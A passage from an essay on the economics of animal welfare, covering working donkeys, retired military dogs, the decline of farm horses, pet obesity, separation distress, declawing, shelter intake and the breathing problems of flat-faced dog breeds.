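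The areas may have differed before the programmes began, so the comparison can't show how much the programmes achieved. If they did reduce the wounds, many of those wounds probably weren't caused by owners who profited from wearing their donkeys out, since advice alone would have given such owners little reason to change.

### Animals driven by someone other than the owner

A person who rents a donkey by the day has a stronger reason to overwork it than its owner does. Suppose one more trip earns $1 but raises the chance of ruining a $200 donkey by one percentage point. An owner who drives the donkey himself gains $1 and loses $2 on average, so he should stop for the day. A renter who keeps the fare and isn't liable for the donkey gains by making the trip. Employers who leased convicts from American states had a similar incentive to overwork them.

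A driver on a fixed wage doesn't gain from the extra trip, but he may still whip the donkey to finish work sooner. The owner can reduce both problems by asking the renter for a deposit or inspecting the animal when it comes back. These measures work better for fresh wounds than for gradual joint damage, which may not show until several other people have driven the animal.

The overall figures from Oromia, Meru and Karachi don't separate animals driven by their owners from hired ones, so they can't show how large this effect is. A fair comparison would need animals doing the same work with the same loads, and would have to allow for income, because someone who owns ten carts and rents them out can probably afford more feed than someone who drives his only donkey. The two groups could therefore look equally thin even if owner-drivers were more careful.

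### Guide dogs and military dogs

A guide dog is expensive to replace because the school pays for its breeding, care and months of training, and many dogs never qualify. Suppose the school spends $50,000 for each dog that qualifies, and that dog would normally work for eight years. If fear or a painful joint forces it to retire two years early, the school loses $12,500 worth of work. A $500 veterinary check for each dog would pay for itself if it prevented one such early retirement in every 25 dogs.

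A guide dog's work also depends on its state of mind. It must stay calm in traffic and refuse a command that would take its user in front of a car. A frightened horse may still pull when somebody whips it, but nobody can rely on a frightened dog to guide a blind person. Relieving the dog's fear or pain therefore has a high marginal return. Relieving boredom may have a much lower one, since a dog that lies quietly under a desk all day is doing what its user needs.

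Expensive training gives a keeper a reason to protect a dog only while the dog can work. An old dog that can no longer work still occupies a kennel and needs more treatment. Guide dog schools usually find retired dogs a home, often with the person they guided or the family that raised them. The schools rely on donors and volunteers, many of whom would object if the schools killed old dogs.

The American military had no such arrangement for much of the twentieth century. In the Second World War, civilians donated thousands of dogs, and the military returned them to their families or let them retire with their handlers, according to *Vietnam War Dogs* (2016). By the Vietnam War, the military owned the dogs and counted them as surplus equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army K-9 Corps* reports that around 4,000 dogs served in Vietnam and saved around 10,000 lives, but only 204 returned, none of them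 as pets. Many soldiers tried without success to find or adopt the dogs they had worked with.

Until 2000 the US military routinely euthanized its dogs when they retired. A spokesman for Lackland Air Force Base, which trains them, told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that military kennels had no provision for doing anything else. Some handlers would gladly have paid for a dog's care, but they couldn't decide what happened to it.

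In 2000 Congress passed Robby's Law, which allows people to adopt retired military dogs. The Washington Times (2015) recounts that the military euthanized Robby, the dog the law was named after, while his former handler was trying to adopt him. By 2014 Lackland was placing 300 to 400 dogs a year, according to *New Lives for Old Dogs* (2014). The law let someone who valued an old dog take over the cost of keeping it, even though the dog was no more useful to the military than before.

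The military still euthanized some dogs. The law requires the Secretary of Defense to report the number each year, and one report gave a total of 122, according to the US War Dogs Heritage Museum's *Robby's Law*. Dogs that retired overseas also remained at risk, because they weren't eligible for military transport home. Congress rewrote the law in 2015, and former handlers now have priority when a dog becomes available.

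### What the engine did to horse numbers

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to fewer than three million in 1959. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). The later animal counts come from the census of agriculture, published by the U.S. Department of Agriculture.

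| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | over 25 million |
| 1945 | 11.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1954 | 4.1 million |
| 1959 | 2.9 million |

The population shrank by about 3% a year from 1920 to 1945, and by about 10% a year from then until 1954. If horses live for 15 to 20 years, 5 to 7% of a herd of mixed ages will die each year. So before 1945, farmers could have reduced their herds just by breeding fewer foals, which harms no living horse. Fewer births alone can't explain the faster fall after 1945 unless the remaining horses were already old. Some probably left farms for other homes, and others went to slaughter. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a 1959 USDA report by Csorba, includes a section on horsemeat for animal food.

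Horses also became cheaper as farmers stopped needing them. The average farm horse was worth $105.85 in 1910–14 and $84.40 at the start of 1939, according to *1938* (2013). Horses therefore lost some of the protection that a high price gives.

The horses that stayed on farms had less to do. Csorba found that by 1956 farmers used them mainly to pull light equipment such as planters and cultivators, and that the average horse-drawn machine covered far less than half the acreage it had covered in 1941. A horse that works fewer days still eats every day, so each job costs its owner more. This gives a farmer who already has a tractor another reason to get rid of the horse.

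British railways took longer to give up their last horses. They owned 27,826 for shunting and cartage in 1913 and 9,077 in 1945, according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016). The last one retired in 1967.

American horse numbers later recovered, but people now keep horses mainly for riding, showing and racing rather than farm work. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* gives a census count of 3.7 million horses and related animals on farms in 2002, up 19.3% from 1997. An industry estimate for 2003, using a different method, was 9.2 million horses. In 1863, Butler named the horse among the animals that people treated kindly because they needed them. Most owners today don't need their horses and keep them because they like them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, uses this point to argue that humans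 could meet the horse's fate.

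## Companion dogs and cats: wellbeing as the owner sees it

Someone who keeps a dog or cat for company gains directly when the animal fares well. The owner sells nothing, so R in the rule R′ + V′ = C′ is usually zero, and nearly all the owner's benefit comes from V, the value the owner places on the animal's wellbeing. The fourth of the six questions, whether the keeper can see the wellbeing, therefore matters more here than on a farm. A dairy farmer who overlooks a cow's sore foot may still notice a drop in her milk, but a dog owner has no similar record to check.

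### Spending on animals with no resale value

Gay (2010), in *Companion Animal Capital*, compares what owners spend on a pet with what it would sell for. Basic care for a dog then cost about $1,500 a year, so the owner of a seven-year-old toy poodle had spent about $10,500 on an animal that would sell for $100 to $200. Gay, an economist, assumes that owners are rational and concludes that the sale price leaves out most of what they get from the dog.

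His model treats a pet as part employee and part investment. As an employee, the pet guards the house, entertains its owner and goes on walks. Its "shadow wage" is the market value of these services minus the cost of its keep. As an investment, it gains value as the owner spends time and money on it and grows attached. Its value rises while it is young, peaks when it is healthy and fully trained, and declines towards the end of its life, but stays above its starting value. A worn-out streetcar horse, by contrast, was worth about a sixth of what the London company had paid for it.

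Gay didn't have the data to estimate the wage or the attachment, so he calculated a minimum from the owner's costs. Over 12 years, including the interest the money could have earned, this minimum came to $25,000 for a dog and $17,535 for a cat. It is valid only if owners get at least as much value from a pet as they spend on it, and some may keep paying out of duty. In the model, spending on food and gifts can strengthen the bond, so an owner who overfeeds a dog could appear to value it more.

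Attachment also changes the replacement cost. The poodle's owner could buy another for $200, but it wouldn't be the same dog.

People other than the owner don't share this reason to be careful. After one dog killed another in Delaware, a court ruled in 2009 that the dead dog's owner could recover no more than its market value, as with a rug or a vase. Gay points out that drivers and veterinarians have little financial reason to avoid killing a pet if they would owe only a few hundred dollars.

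### What a dog's life is worth to its owner

Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2019), in *Monetizing Bowser*, estimated this value from a survey of 4,682 American dog owners. The survey asked most of them to imagine a new strain of dog flu with a 12% chance of killing their dog within a year, and a vaccine that would cut the risk to 2%. Each owner saw one price, drawn at random between $5 and $3,000, and said whether they would pay it. The researchers counted a yes as a no if the owner's certainty was below 8 out of 10.

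The average owner would pay an estimated $676. If ten owners each paid that much, the vaccine would save one dog on average, so the value of a dog's life is

$676 / (0.12 − 0.02) = $6,760.

Carlson and colleagues thought this figure was probably too low, partly because some of the answers they discarded may have been sincere, so they recommended $10,000. Weimer and Vining (2024), in *You Bet Your (Dog's) Life*, explain how regulators can use such a figure to judge rules that affect dogs' risk of dying.

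The amounts owners said they would pay weren't closely proportional to the reduction in risk. Another group of owners considered a vaccine that cut the risk by only six percentage points. At the same value per point, they would have paid about $406, but their average was $603. Income made no measurable difference to the amounts, which is odd if people were treating the vaccine as a real purchase.

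The first group had read that the flu killed dogs suddenly, while a third group read that it caused severe pain, coughing and choking before death. The third group would pay $715, only $39 more than the first, and the difference could be due to chance. The survey is therefore good evidence that owners want their dogs to stay alive, but weak evidence of how much they would pay to spare them suffering.

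### When the owner can't see the difference

An owner can respond only to *perceived wellbeing*, the wellbeing that the owner believes the animal has. Let *v* be what one more unit of perceived wellbeing is worth to the owner, and let p′ be how much a small improvement in the animal's conditions changes what the owner perceives. Then

V′ = *v* × p′.

For a devoted owner, *v* is large. But if the improvement makes no visible difference, p′ is zero and so is V′, and the owner has no reason to pay for it. Affection can even do harm when something looks good for the animal but isn't, because p′ then has the wrong sign.

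### Overfeeding

Food is the clearest example, since a dog that eagerly eats a treat looks happy. The Association for Pet Obesity Prevention's *State of Pet Obesity in the United States* (2022) reports that veterinary professionals judged 59% of the dogs and 61% of the cats they assessed to be overweight or obese. Petfood Industry's *Pet obesity insights* reports that only 35% of dog owners and 33% of cat owners described their pets that way in the association's 2024 survey of owners. The two surveys covered different animals, and the second had only 322 American owners.

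A Swedish study, *Dog Owners' Perceptions of Canine Body Composition*, avoids this problem because owners and veterinary staff scored the same dogs. In 82 comparisons, owners scored the dog lower than the staff did 29 times and higher four times. Of the 29 dogs whose weight owners underestimated, 21 were overweight.

In a French study, *The Perception of the Body Condition of Cats and Dogs*, the odds that an owner would underestimate a dog's condition were about 81 times higher if the dog was overweight. For example, if owners underestimated 5% of the other dogs, they would underestimate about 81% of the overweight ones. The true ratio could be anywhere from 28 to 288. One explanation is that most owners call their pet normal whatever its shape, so they would judge normal animals correctly and underestimate fat ones. Owners with a second dog judged better, perhaps because they could compare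 the two.

Most owners now seem to know that excess weight is harmful. *Overweight and Obesity in Dogs and Cats*, a 2026 review, cites a 2006 survey in which 0.3% of American and Australian owners saw obesity as a health concern, and a 2023 survey in which 99% of Swedish dog owners agreed it could have negative consequences. But owners who know this won't cut their dog's meals if it looks normal to them. The review also covers the criticism that veterinarians fail their patients by not telling owners when an animal is overweight.

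The harm from obesity is large. *Life expectancy tables for dogs and cats derived from clinical data* puts life expectancy at birth 1.5 years lower for obese dogs than for dogs closer to the ideal weight. Illness can cause weight gain, so obesity may not explain the whole difference. A feeding experiment published in 2002 gives stronger evidence of causation. Researchers paired 48 Labrador puppies and fed one of each pair 25% less than the other throughout their lives. The leaner dogs lived to a median of 13 years and the others to 11.2. Among British shorthair cats in Australia, those heavier in their first year also had shorter lives.

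By their own valuation, owners lose more than they gain by overfeeding a dog. Carlson and colleagues' main estimate was $1,230 for each year of a dog's life, so the 1.5 lost years are worth about $1,800 to the owner, or somewhat less today because they come at the end of the dog's life. Smaller meals would also save money on food. A chicken farmer earns more by crowding his birds, but the dog's owner gets only the pleasure of feeding the dog and some relief from its begging.

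### Dogs left alone

Distress while the owner is out is harder to notice than excess weight. Surveys of owners commonly find signs of it in around a fifth of dogs, mainly barking, chewed doors and soiled floors, which owners discover on coming home or hear about from neighbours. Panting, pacing and refusing food leave no trace unless somebody films the dog. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, tells owners that eight in ten dogs find it hard to cope alone and that half show no obvious signs. Filmed samples have been small, so the true share is uncertain.

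The destructive dogs do seem to be in a poor state generally. British researchers gave the judgement-bias test to dogs in rescue centres and found that those that reacted worst to being alone were also slower to approach the bowl in the middle. An owner who blames chewed furniture on spite or boredom may punish a dog that chewed it out of fear.

A dog's greeting can also mislead its owner. When Swedish researchers filmed dogs whose owners had left them for half an hour, two hours or four hours, the dogs greeted their owners more intensely after the two longer absences. An owner met at the door by an affectionate dog may conclude that it had a good day.

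A cheap camera would show many owners how their dogs behave when left alone, but some of the remedies are expensive. A dog walker who charged $20 a visit and came on 230 working days a year would cost the owner $4,600, nearly four times what Carlson and colleagues' respondents would pay for another year of the dog's life. Many owners would presumably decide that the dog could cope without one. Gradually training the dog to tolerate absence costs less, but it takes weeks of patience and doesn't give the dog any company.

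### Cats indoors and outdoors

Most American owners keep their cats indoors, while most British owners let them out. Either way, the cat goes without something it needs. Cars are a leading cause of death among young cats in Britain, and cats that roam also fight, catch infections and get lost. An indoor cat is safer but can't hunt, patrol a territory or get away from a cat it dislikes, and indoor cats tend to be less active and heavier.

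Owners can easily miss boredom in an indoor cat, because bored and contented cats both mostly sleep, whereas a death on the road is obvious. Counting deaths or veterinary bills would therefore favour keeping every cat inside, even if some would be better off going out despite the risk. How much risk is worth taking to let a cat outdoors depends on the cat and the street, and nobody has measured it well. Owners can avoid part of the choice with a fenced garden or an outdoor enclosure, or by giving an indoor cat high perches and food it has to work for.

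Indoor cats scratch furniture, and some owners have them declawed. The surgeon amputates the last bone of each toe, usually on the front feet. Like trimming a hen's beak, this is decoupling, because it protects the sofa whether or not the cat has anything suitable to scratch. Declawed cats often go on making the scratching movements, just as caged hens go through the motions of dust bathing.

In an American comparison of 137 declawed cats with 137 that still had their claws, the declawed cats had about three times the odds of back pain, over four times the odds of biting and seven times the odds of soiling outside the litter box. Owners who were willing to declaw may have differed in other ways, but sore feet are a plausible reason for a cat to avoid digging in litter. Because the pain may show only as bad behaviour, an affectionate owner can easily miss its connection to the operation.

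Defenders of declawing argue that it keeps cats in homes that would otherwise give them up. British Columbia banned declawing in 2018, and researchers who checked the records of a large shelter network there found no rise in cats surrendered for destructive behaviour. New York became the first American state to ban it in 2019.

### Why affection doesn't protect the animals nobody has chosen

An owner is attached to a particular animal. A household that would pay thousands of dollars to save its own dog may do nothing for an identical dog in a shelter. Someone who wants a puppy can buy one from a breeder, perhaps for its looks, while grown dogs wait for homes.

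American shelters and rescues took in 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2025, according to the ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*:

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 2.8 million | 3 million |
| Adopted | 2 million | 2.2 million |
| Returned to owner (for cats, or to where they lived outdoors) | 542,000 | 362,000 |
| Euthanized | 320,000 | 277,000 |

Strays made up 59% of the intake. Owners surrendered another 30%, or about 1.7 million animals. Americans keep roughly 160 million dogs and cats, so they surrender about 1% of them each year. At that rate, about one animal in eight would be surrendered over a 12-year life, if none were surrendered twice. This estimate leaves out the strays that were pets whose owners never came for them.

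Some owners surrender pets they still care about. The ASPCA names lack of veterinary care, pet-friendly housing and behavioural support among the reasons families lose their pets. Such an owner is like the donkey driver who can't afford to rest a wounded animal. V may be as large as ever, but the owner lacks the money or a lease that allows pets.

Shelters euthanized about one animal for every ten they took in, and some of those euthanized were too sick or dangerous to place. Best Friends Animal Society's *New Data Shows Sharpest Drop in U.S. Animal Shelter Deaths Since 2020* (2026), which uses a separate count, reports 34,000 fewer killings in 2025 than in 2024. For cats, however, a broader measure that includes other losses, such as deaths in a shelter's care, rose by 4%.

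Deaths can rise quickly when a shelter is full, as they did in Los Angeles. In the first half of 2026, the city's shelters took in about 390 more kittens than a year earlier, an increase of 8%, but euthanized roughly 270 more, an increase of 43%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Euthanasia rates of cats and kittens are on the rise* (2026). Many of the kittens arrived before enough foster homes were ready. The city had also raised the value of its free sterilisation voucher for cats from $70 to $120 without raising the budget, so the same sum buys 42% fewer vouchers. In July it added $1 million for sterilisation, which should reduce the number of kittens born without a home.

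## Flat-faced dogs: breeding for looks against health

A buyer's affection can harm a dog if the feature that attracts the buyer also makes the dog ill. People have bred pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs to be *brachycephalic*, meaning short-skulled and flat-faced. Many buyers love the flat face, but it can make breathing difficult for the dog.

Flat-faced dogs illustrate the fifth of the six questions, whether the keeper can change the animal so that the payoff no longer depends on its wellbeing. Dog breeders make the change by choosing which dogs to mate, so the puppies inherit it, whereas farmers who trim hens' beaks have to do it again with every flock. A pug that struggles to breathe still has the look its owner wanted, so much of the payoff remains despite the illness.

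### What a short skull does to the rest of the dog

Breeders shortened the bones of the face, but the soft tissue inside didn't shrink to match. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* explains that the soft palate and the tongue have too little room and can block the airway. The nostrils are often narrow as well.

A slightly narrower airway can be much harder to breathe through. When air flows smoothly through a round tube of radius *r*, the resistance is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so a tube that is 20% narrower has about 2.4 times the resistance. This is only a rough guide, because a dog's nose is neither round nor smooth. A dog with a narrowed airway has to suck harder to get the same air, and the suction makes the soft tissue swell and pulls it further into the airway. Over time, the cartilage of the voice box can weaken and fold inwards. Vets call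 the whole condition brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS.

Flat-faced dogs overheat easily. Dogs sweat very little, so they cool themselves mainly by panting, which evaporates water from the moist lining of the nose and mouth. Flat-faced dogs have less of this lining, and panting through a blocked airway takes more effort, which produces more heat. Extra fat makes overheating worse, so overfeeding is especially dangerous for these breeds.

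Other problems have the same origin. The eyes sit in shallow sockets and bulge, so they are easy to scratch. Skin that would cover a longer muzzle lies in folds, where moisture collects and infections start. Puppies with large heads have to pass through their mother's narrow hips. French bulldogs also have a screw tail, which comes from misshapen vertebrae. The same defect higher up the spine can press on the spinal cord.

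*Evaluation of the Submaximal Treadmill-Based Fitness Test in Six Brachycephalic Breeds* notes that there is no definitive list of brachycephalic (flat-faced) breeds because researchers use different criteria. Some compare the skull's width with its length, and others use the proportions or the angle of the face.

### Grading a dog's breathing

Dogs with similar faces can breathe quite differently, so researchers at the University of Cambridge developed an exercise test. An assessor listens to the dog's throat with a stethoscope, has the dog trot for three minutes, and listens again. *BOAS in the Boston Terrier*, which tested 104 dogs, defines the grades:

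- Grade 0: no abnormal noise and no difficulty breathing.
- Grade 1: some noise, but the dog exercises normally.
- Grade 2: moderate disease that a vet would consider significant.
- Grade 3: severe disease, in which the dog can't exercise or shows distress, such as gums turning blue from lack of oxygen.

Researchers usually count Grades 0 and 1 as unaffected, so a dog can snort after a short run and still pass.

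In *Characterisation of Brachycephalic Obstructive Airway Syndrome in French Bulldogs*, Liu, Sargan and colleagues (2015) put 89 French bulldogs and 20 dogs with longer faces in a chamber that measures breathing without sedation, to check such grades against the machine's measurements. *Anatomical, functional, and blood-born predictors of severity of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome* compared several simple methods and found the exercise test the most reliable for French bulldogs. It also notes that the Cambridge test doesn't check directly for overheating.

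*A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, published in 2026, extended the test to 898 dogs of 14 breeds. It excluded dogs that had already had airway surgery. Excluding them makes the grades easier to interpret but probably makes the breeds look healthier than they are, since vets operate on the worst cases.

### What British vets recorded

Two studies used 2016 records from British veterinary clinics. *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Sahota and colleagues, 2022) compared 4,308 pugs with 21,835 other dogs. *French Bulldogs differ to other dogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Packer and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,781 French bulldogs with 21,850 other dogs. The odds in the table allow for differences in age, sex, body weight, insurance and veterinary group. A figure of 2 means that the breed's odds are twice those of other dogs.

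| Recorded in 2016 | Pugs | Odds against other dogs | French bulldogs | Odds against other dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOAS | 6.6% | 53.9 | 5.5% | 30.9 |
| Narrow nostrils | 2.7% | 51.3 | 1.8% | 42.1 |
| Ulcer on the eye | 6.8% | 13.0 | 1.6% | 4.4 |
| Inflamed skin folds | 2.3% | 11.0 | 2.2% | 11.2 |
| Obesity | 17.4% | 3.9 | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| At least one disorder | 73.4% | 1.9 | 63.4% | 0.9 |

French bulldogs also had nine times the odds of a difficult birth. They were slightly less likely than other dogs to have any disorder on record, which a breeder could fairly cite, but that figure counts a torn claw and a blocked airway equally. The French bulldogs were also very young, with a median age of 1.5 years. Only 36 were eight or older, too few for an age adjustment to show how the breed fares in old age.

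The vets' figures for breathing problems are almost certainly too low. *Perception of dog health* estimates that about half of bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs have BOAS, many times the share that vets diagnosed in a year. A vet may not record a breathing problem if the owner brings the dog in for a vaccination and doesn't mention its breathing.

### How long flat-faced dogs live

*Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 584,734 British dogs, 284,734 of which had died. Median lifespan was 11.2 years for flat-faced pedigree breeds, 12.8 for breeds with medium skulls and 12.1 for long-faced ones. Pugs lived to a median of 11.6 years, and bulldogs and French bulldogs to 9.8.

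Other estimates of how long French bulldogs live vary widely. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany*, a survey of 574 dogs, gives 8.3 years. It cites 7.7 years for Switzerland, two British estimates of 4.5 and 3.6, and the American Kennel Club's claim of 10 to 12. *Investigating the Life Expectancy at Birth of Companion Dogs in Portugal* gives 6.3 years, the lowest figure among the 20 most common foreign breeds in the Portuguese registry.

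Much of the disagreement probably comes from the breed's sudden popularity. The British estimate of 4.5 years comes from *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues, 2022), which used data only from 30,563 dogs that had died. When a breed's numbers grow quickly, most of its dogs are young, and so are most of those that die.

Suppose that one French bulldog in ten dies at two and the rest die at 12, which gives a true average of 11 years. Registrations with the British Kennel Club rose about 22-fold in ten years, from 1,521 in 2009 to 33,661 in 2019. The dogs now dying at two would then come from a generation 22 times as large as those dying at 12. For every nine dogs that died old, 22 would die young, and the average age at death would be

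(22 × 2 + 9 × 12) / 31 = 4.9 years.

A breed with quite long lives could therefore produce a figure close to the one that alarmed people.

McMillan and colleagues reduced this bias by also counting the years that living dogs had survived so far, and still found that French bulldogs lived 2.7 years less than the average dog. However, a dog whose death nobody reported counts as alive, which makes the estimated lifespan too long, and the researchers warn that a growing breed may still appear shorter-lived than it is. The figures are good evidence that flat-faced breeds die earlier on the whole, but because the study had no data on causes of death, we can't tell from it how much of the gap is due to breathing problems.

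### "Normal for the breed"

*Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. Owners answered questions about how often their dog made certain noises or struggled for breath, and the researchers added the answers into a score out of 40. A score of 8 or more suggests significant airway obstruction, and 39.1% of the dogs scored that high. But when asked directly whether their dog had a breathing problem, only 17.9% of the owners said yes.

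Even if every owner who said yes had a high-scoring dog, at least 54% of the owners of high-scoring dogs saw no problem. In an earlier study that Packer and colleagues cite, more than half of the owners of affected dogs also didn't recognise a breathing problem, and they often explained the signs as normal for the breed.

The score came from these owners' own answers, so they had noticed the noises. But they compared their dog with other pugs or bulldogs, most of which also snore. A dog may sleep sitting up or with a toy in its mouth because this keeps its airway open, and Packer and colleagues suggest that owners may mistake this for a cute habit. Only 2.7% said their dog had a problem with sleeping.

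Most owners also thought their own dog was an exception. Of those surveyed, 63.1% rated their dog healthier than average for its breed and 6.8% rated it less healthy. *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?*, a 2026 interview study, found the same attitude among owners who knew their breed was prone to disease. They cited a responsible breeder or their dog's stamina on walks as evidence that their dog was an exception.

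Packer and colleagues recruited owners through breed forums and social media, so the sample isn't representative. About two thirds of its pugs and French bulldogs were insured, compared with roughly one in eight in the clinic records. These owners may have been unusually attentive, or unusually likely to have had a sick dog. Neither explains why an owner would describe laboured breathing and then say there was no problem.

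### Why people buy the breed, and buy it again

Ignorance explains only part of the demand. In *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!*, a 2025 survey, 77.5% of 320 owners said they had known about the breathing disorders before they got their dog. Almost all (95.3%) liked the flat face, and 88.8% liked its resemblance to a human one. Like human babies, these dogs have large eyes, round foreheads and full cheeks, and experiments have found that such features make animals more attractive to people.

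Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues (2017), in *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems*, avoided the forums by drawing owners at random from the Danish dog registry, where registration is compulsory. They analysed answers from 846 owners of four small breeds, about a third of those they had reached. Owners rated how much various considerations had influenced their choice, from 1 to 5:

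| Average rating or score | French bulldog | Cairn terrier |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive appearance | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Breed attributes, including health | 3.88 | 4.10 |
| The dog's personality | 4.37 | 4.19 |
| Attachment to the dog (0 to 92) | 65.1 | 60.5 |

The Cairn terrier served as the comparison because it has no extreme features and about average health. The differences are small, and French bulldog owners evidently cared about more than the face. Their stronger attachment was no longer statistically significant after Sandøe and colleagues adjusted for motives, health problems and how involved the owner was with the dog. But across the four breeds, owners who had chosen their dog for its looks tended to be more attached to it.

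Illness may even strengthen the bond. Among owners of Chihuahuas and Cavalier King Charles spaniels, those whose dogs had more problems were more attached to them, perhaps because nursing an animal makes people fonder of it. Across all four breeds, the link was too weak to rule out chance. If the link is real, sick dogs get better care from their owners, but the owners' disappointment does less to discourage people from breeding more sick dogs.

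Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?*, asked the same 2,168 owners whether they would own the breed again, and 93% said yes. In a Danish survey, only 29% of French bulldog owners said they would "for sure" get the same breed, but owners could also answer "maybe" or "don't know", and just 10% planned to get a different breed or hadn't decided which.

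Experiencing health problems does put some owners off the breed. In the Danish survey, the predicted chance of a firm yes to having the breed again fell from 31% for an owner whose French bulldog had no frequent problems to about 20% with one and 12% with two. In Packer and colleagues' survey, each additional breathing-related problem cut the odds of wanting the breed again by 46%. At that rate, if 93% of owners were willing at first, 79% would still be willing after two more problems.

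Owners were more cautious when advising others, and only 65.5% would recommend the breed to someone getting a first dog. Those who advised against it mentioned illness and expense, while those in favour praised the dogs' loving nature and said they suited a small home and a sedentary life. A dog that can't run far is convenient for an owner who doesn't want to run far either, so the owner can mistake exercise intolerance for an easy temperament.

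The buyer's choice can be written as a comparison. Let *a* be the pleasure the buyer gets from a slightly flatter face, *h* the harm it does to the dog, *v* what the buyer would give to spare the dog one unit of harm, and *q* the share of the harm that the buyer foresees. The buyer prefers the flatter face as long as

*a* > *qvh*.

If buyers foresee only half the harm, the full harm has to matter to them more than twice as much as the pleasure before they choose a different dog. Telling them about disease raises *q*, the share of the harm they foresee, but it stays low for buyers who expect their own dog to be the healthy exception.

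### The breeder, the buyer and the dog

The third question is who bears the loss when the animal falls ill. A breeder gets the whole price when the puppy is about eight weeks old, and most health problems appear later. In Swedish insurance data that Sandøe and colleagues used, the median age at a French bulldog's first expensive visit to the vet was 1.6 years for males and 1.8 for females, compared with nearly eight for Cairn terriers.

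After the sale, the buyer pays for the dog's care. In Packer and colleagues' 2019 survey, the median veterinary cost was £222 a year, but a quarter of owners had paid more than £615. One dog in five had already had surgery for a problem related to its shape, most often to widen the nostrils or correct the eyelids, although half the dogs were little more than two years old. Insurance spreads these bills among owners, but the breeder still pays none of them. The dog suffers from any problems that treatment can't fix or that its owner considers normal.

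Birth is the only point at which the breeder pays directly for the dog's shape, and surgery makes that cost bearable. In the same survey, about 43% of bulldog and French bulldog females that had been bred from had needed at least one caesarean, compared with 15% of pugs. Suppose a breeder sells a litter of five flat-faced puppies for £1,500 each and pays £2,000 for the caesarean, leaving £5,500. Five longer-faced puppies born without surgery would bring in £5,000 at £1,000 each. The flat-faced litter earns more as long as each puppy sells for over £400 more than a longer-faced one.

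A female that can't give birth unaided would once have left few descendants. With caesareans and artificial insemination, a breeder can go on selling the puppies of dogs that have trouble mating or giving birth. This decouples the breeder's income from the dogs' wellbeing, and it also removes natural selection against the body shape that caused the problem. Since 2012 the British Kennel Club has refused to register puppies born by caesarean if the mother has had two before, but Packer and colleagues point out that the rule gives breeders a reason not to report the operations.

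Buyers' experience is slow to affect the market. Only 13% of the Danish French bulldog owners had owned the breed before, compared with 43% of the Cairn terrier owners. In a boom, most customers are new, and those who learn from a bad experience may not buy another dog for a decade. *The canine welfare, public health and environmental impact of systemic under-regulation*, a 2025 review of the British puppy trade, cites a study in which 46.9% of online advertisements were for breeds with disorders linked to their shape.

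### Folded ears and flat-faced cats

In cats, the harm is easier to separate from some looks than from others. A Scottish Fold's ears bend forward because a single gene weakens its cartilage, and the same gene damages the cartilage in its joints. All cats with folded ears have some degree of this disease, which can make walking and jumping painful. Breeders can't select a healthy Fold because the folded ears are a symptom of the disease. The Netherlands had already banned breeding Folds, and since January 2026 it has also banned acquiring them, though owners may keep cats born and microchipped before then. A flat face, by contrast, varies by degrees, so a Persian cat with a somewhat longer nose is still recognisably a Persian. Flat-faced cats can also develop BOAS. *Characterization of Brachycephalic Obstructive Airway Syndrome in Cats Using Barometric Whole-Body Plethysmography* (Chen, Caro-Vadillo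 and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that measured cats' breathing in a chamber, as researchers had done with French bulldogs.

### Breeding from dogs that pass a test

Kennel clubs generally prefer health tests to bans, because tests preserve the breed and exclude only the worst-affected dogs from breeding. The British Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge launched the exercise test as a scheme for breeders in 2019. The Fédération Cynologique Internationale, the international kennel federation, has recommended it to its members for bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs.

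*Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* reports that 77% of 810 dogs tested between 2017 and 2022 had Grade 0 or 1. Barring the rest from breeding would have excluded fewer than one dog in four, which weakens the objection that strict rules would leave too few parents and cause inbreeding. But testers also graded the nostrils of 563 dogs and found moderate or severe narrowing in nearly half. A rule that also excluded those dogs would cut the number of parents much more.

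The Finnish dogs also weren't a random sample. Breeders have little reason to bring a dog they suspect will fail, so the breeds as a whole may breathe worse than the dogs tested. A pass at one year old doesn't guarantee good breathing at five. Because Grade 1 counts as a pass, breeders can follow the rule indefinitely and still produce dogs with noisy breathing. Whether the next generation breathes better depends on how strongly the grades run in families and how many breeders take part.

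Many breeders would accept stricter rules. In *Awareness, experiences, and opinions by owners, breeders, show judges, and veterinarians*, 57.7% of breeders of flat-faced dogs favoured further action and 54.7% favoured banning individual dogs from breeding. Among breeders of other dogs, who would lose nothing from such rules, the shares were 78.9% and 87.5%.

The Innate Health Assessment, a newer British tool, is a checklist of ten visible features across the whole dog, including a flat face, bulging eyes and heavy skin folds. It requires no laboratory or exercise test, and a buyer could use it on a puppy's parents. Its supporters in Parliament's animal welfare group hope councils will use it when they license breeders. In England, though, people who breed only one or two litters a year usually don't need a licence unless they are running a business. A dog with a hidden airway blockage can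 also pass the checklist, so it would work better alongside the exercise test than as a replacement.

### The Dutch rule on skulls

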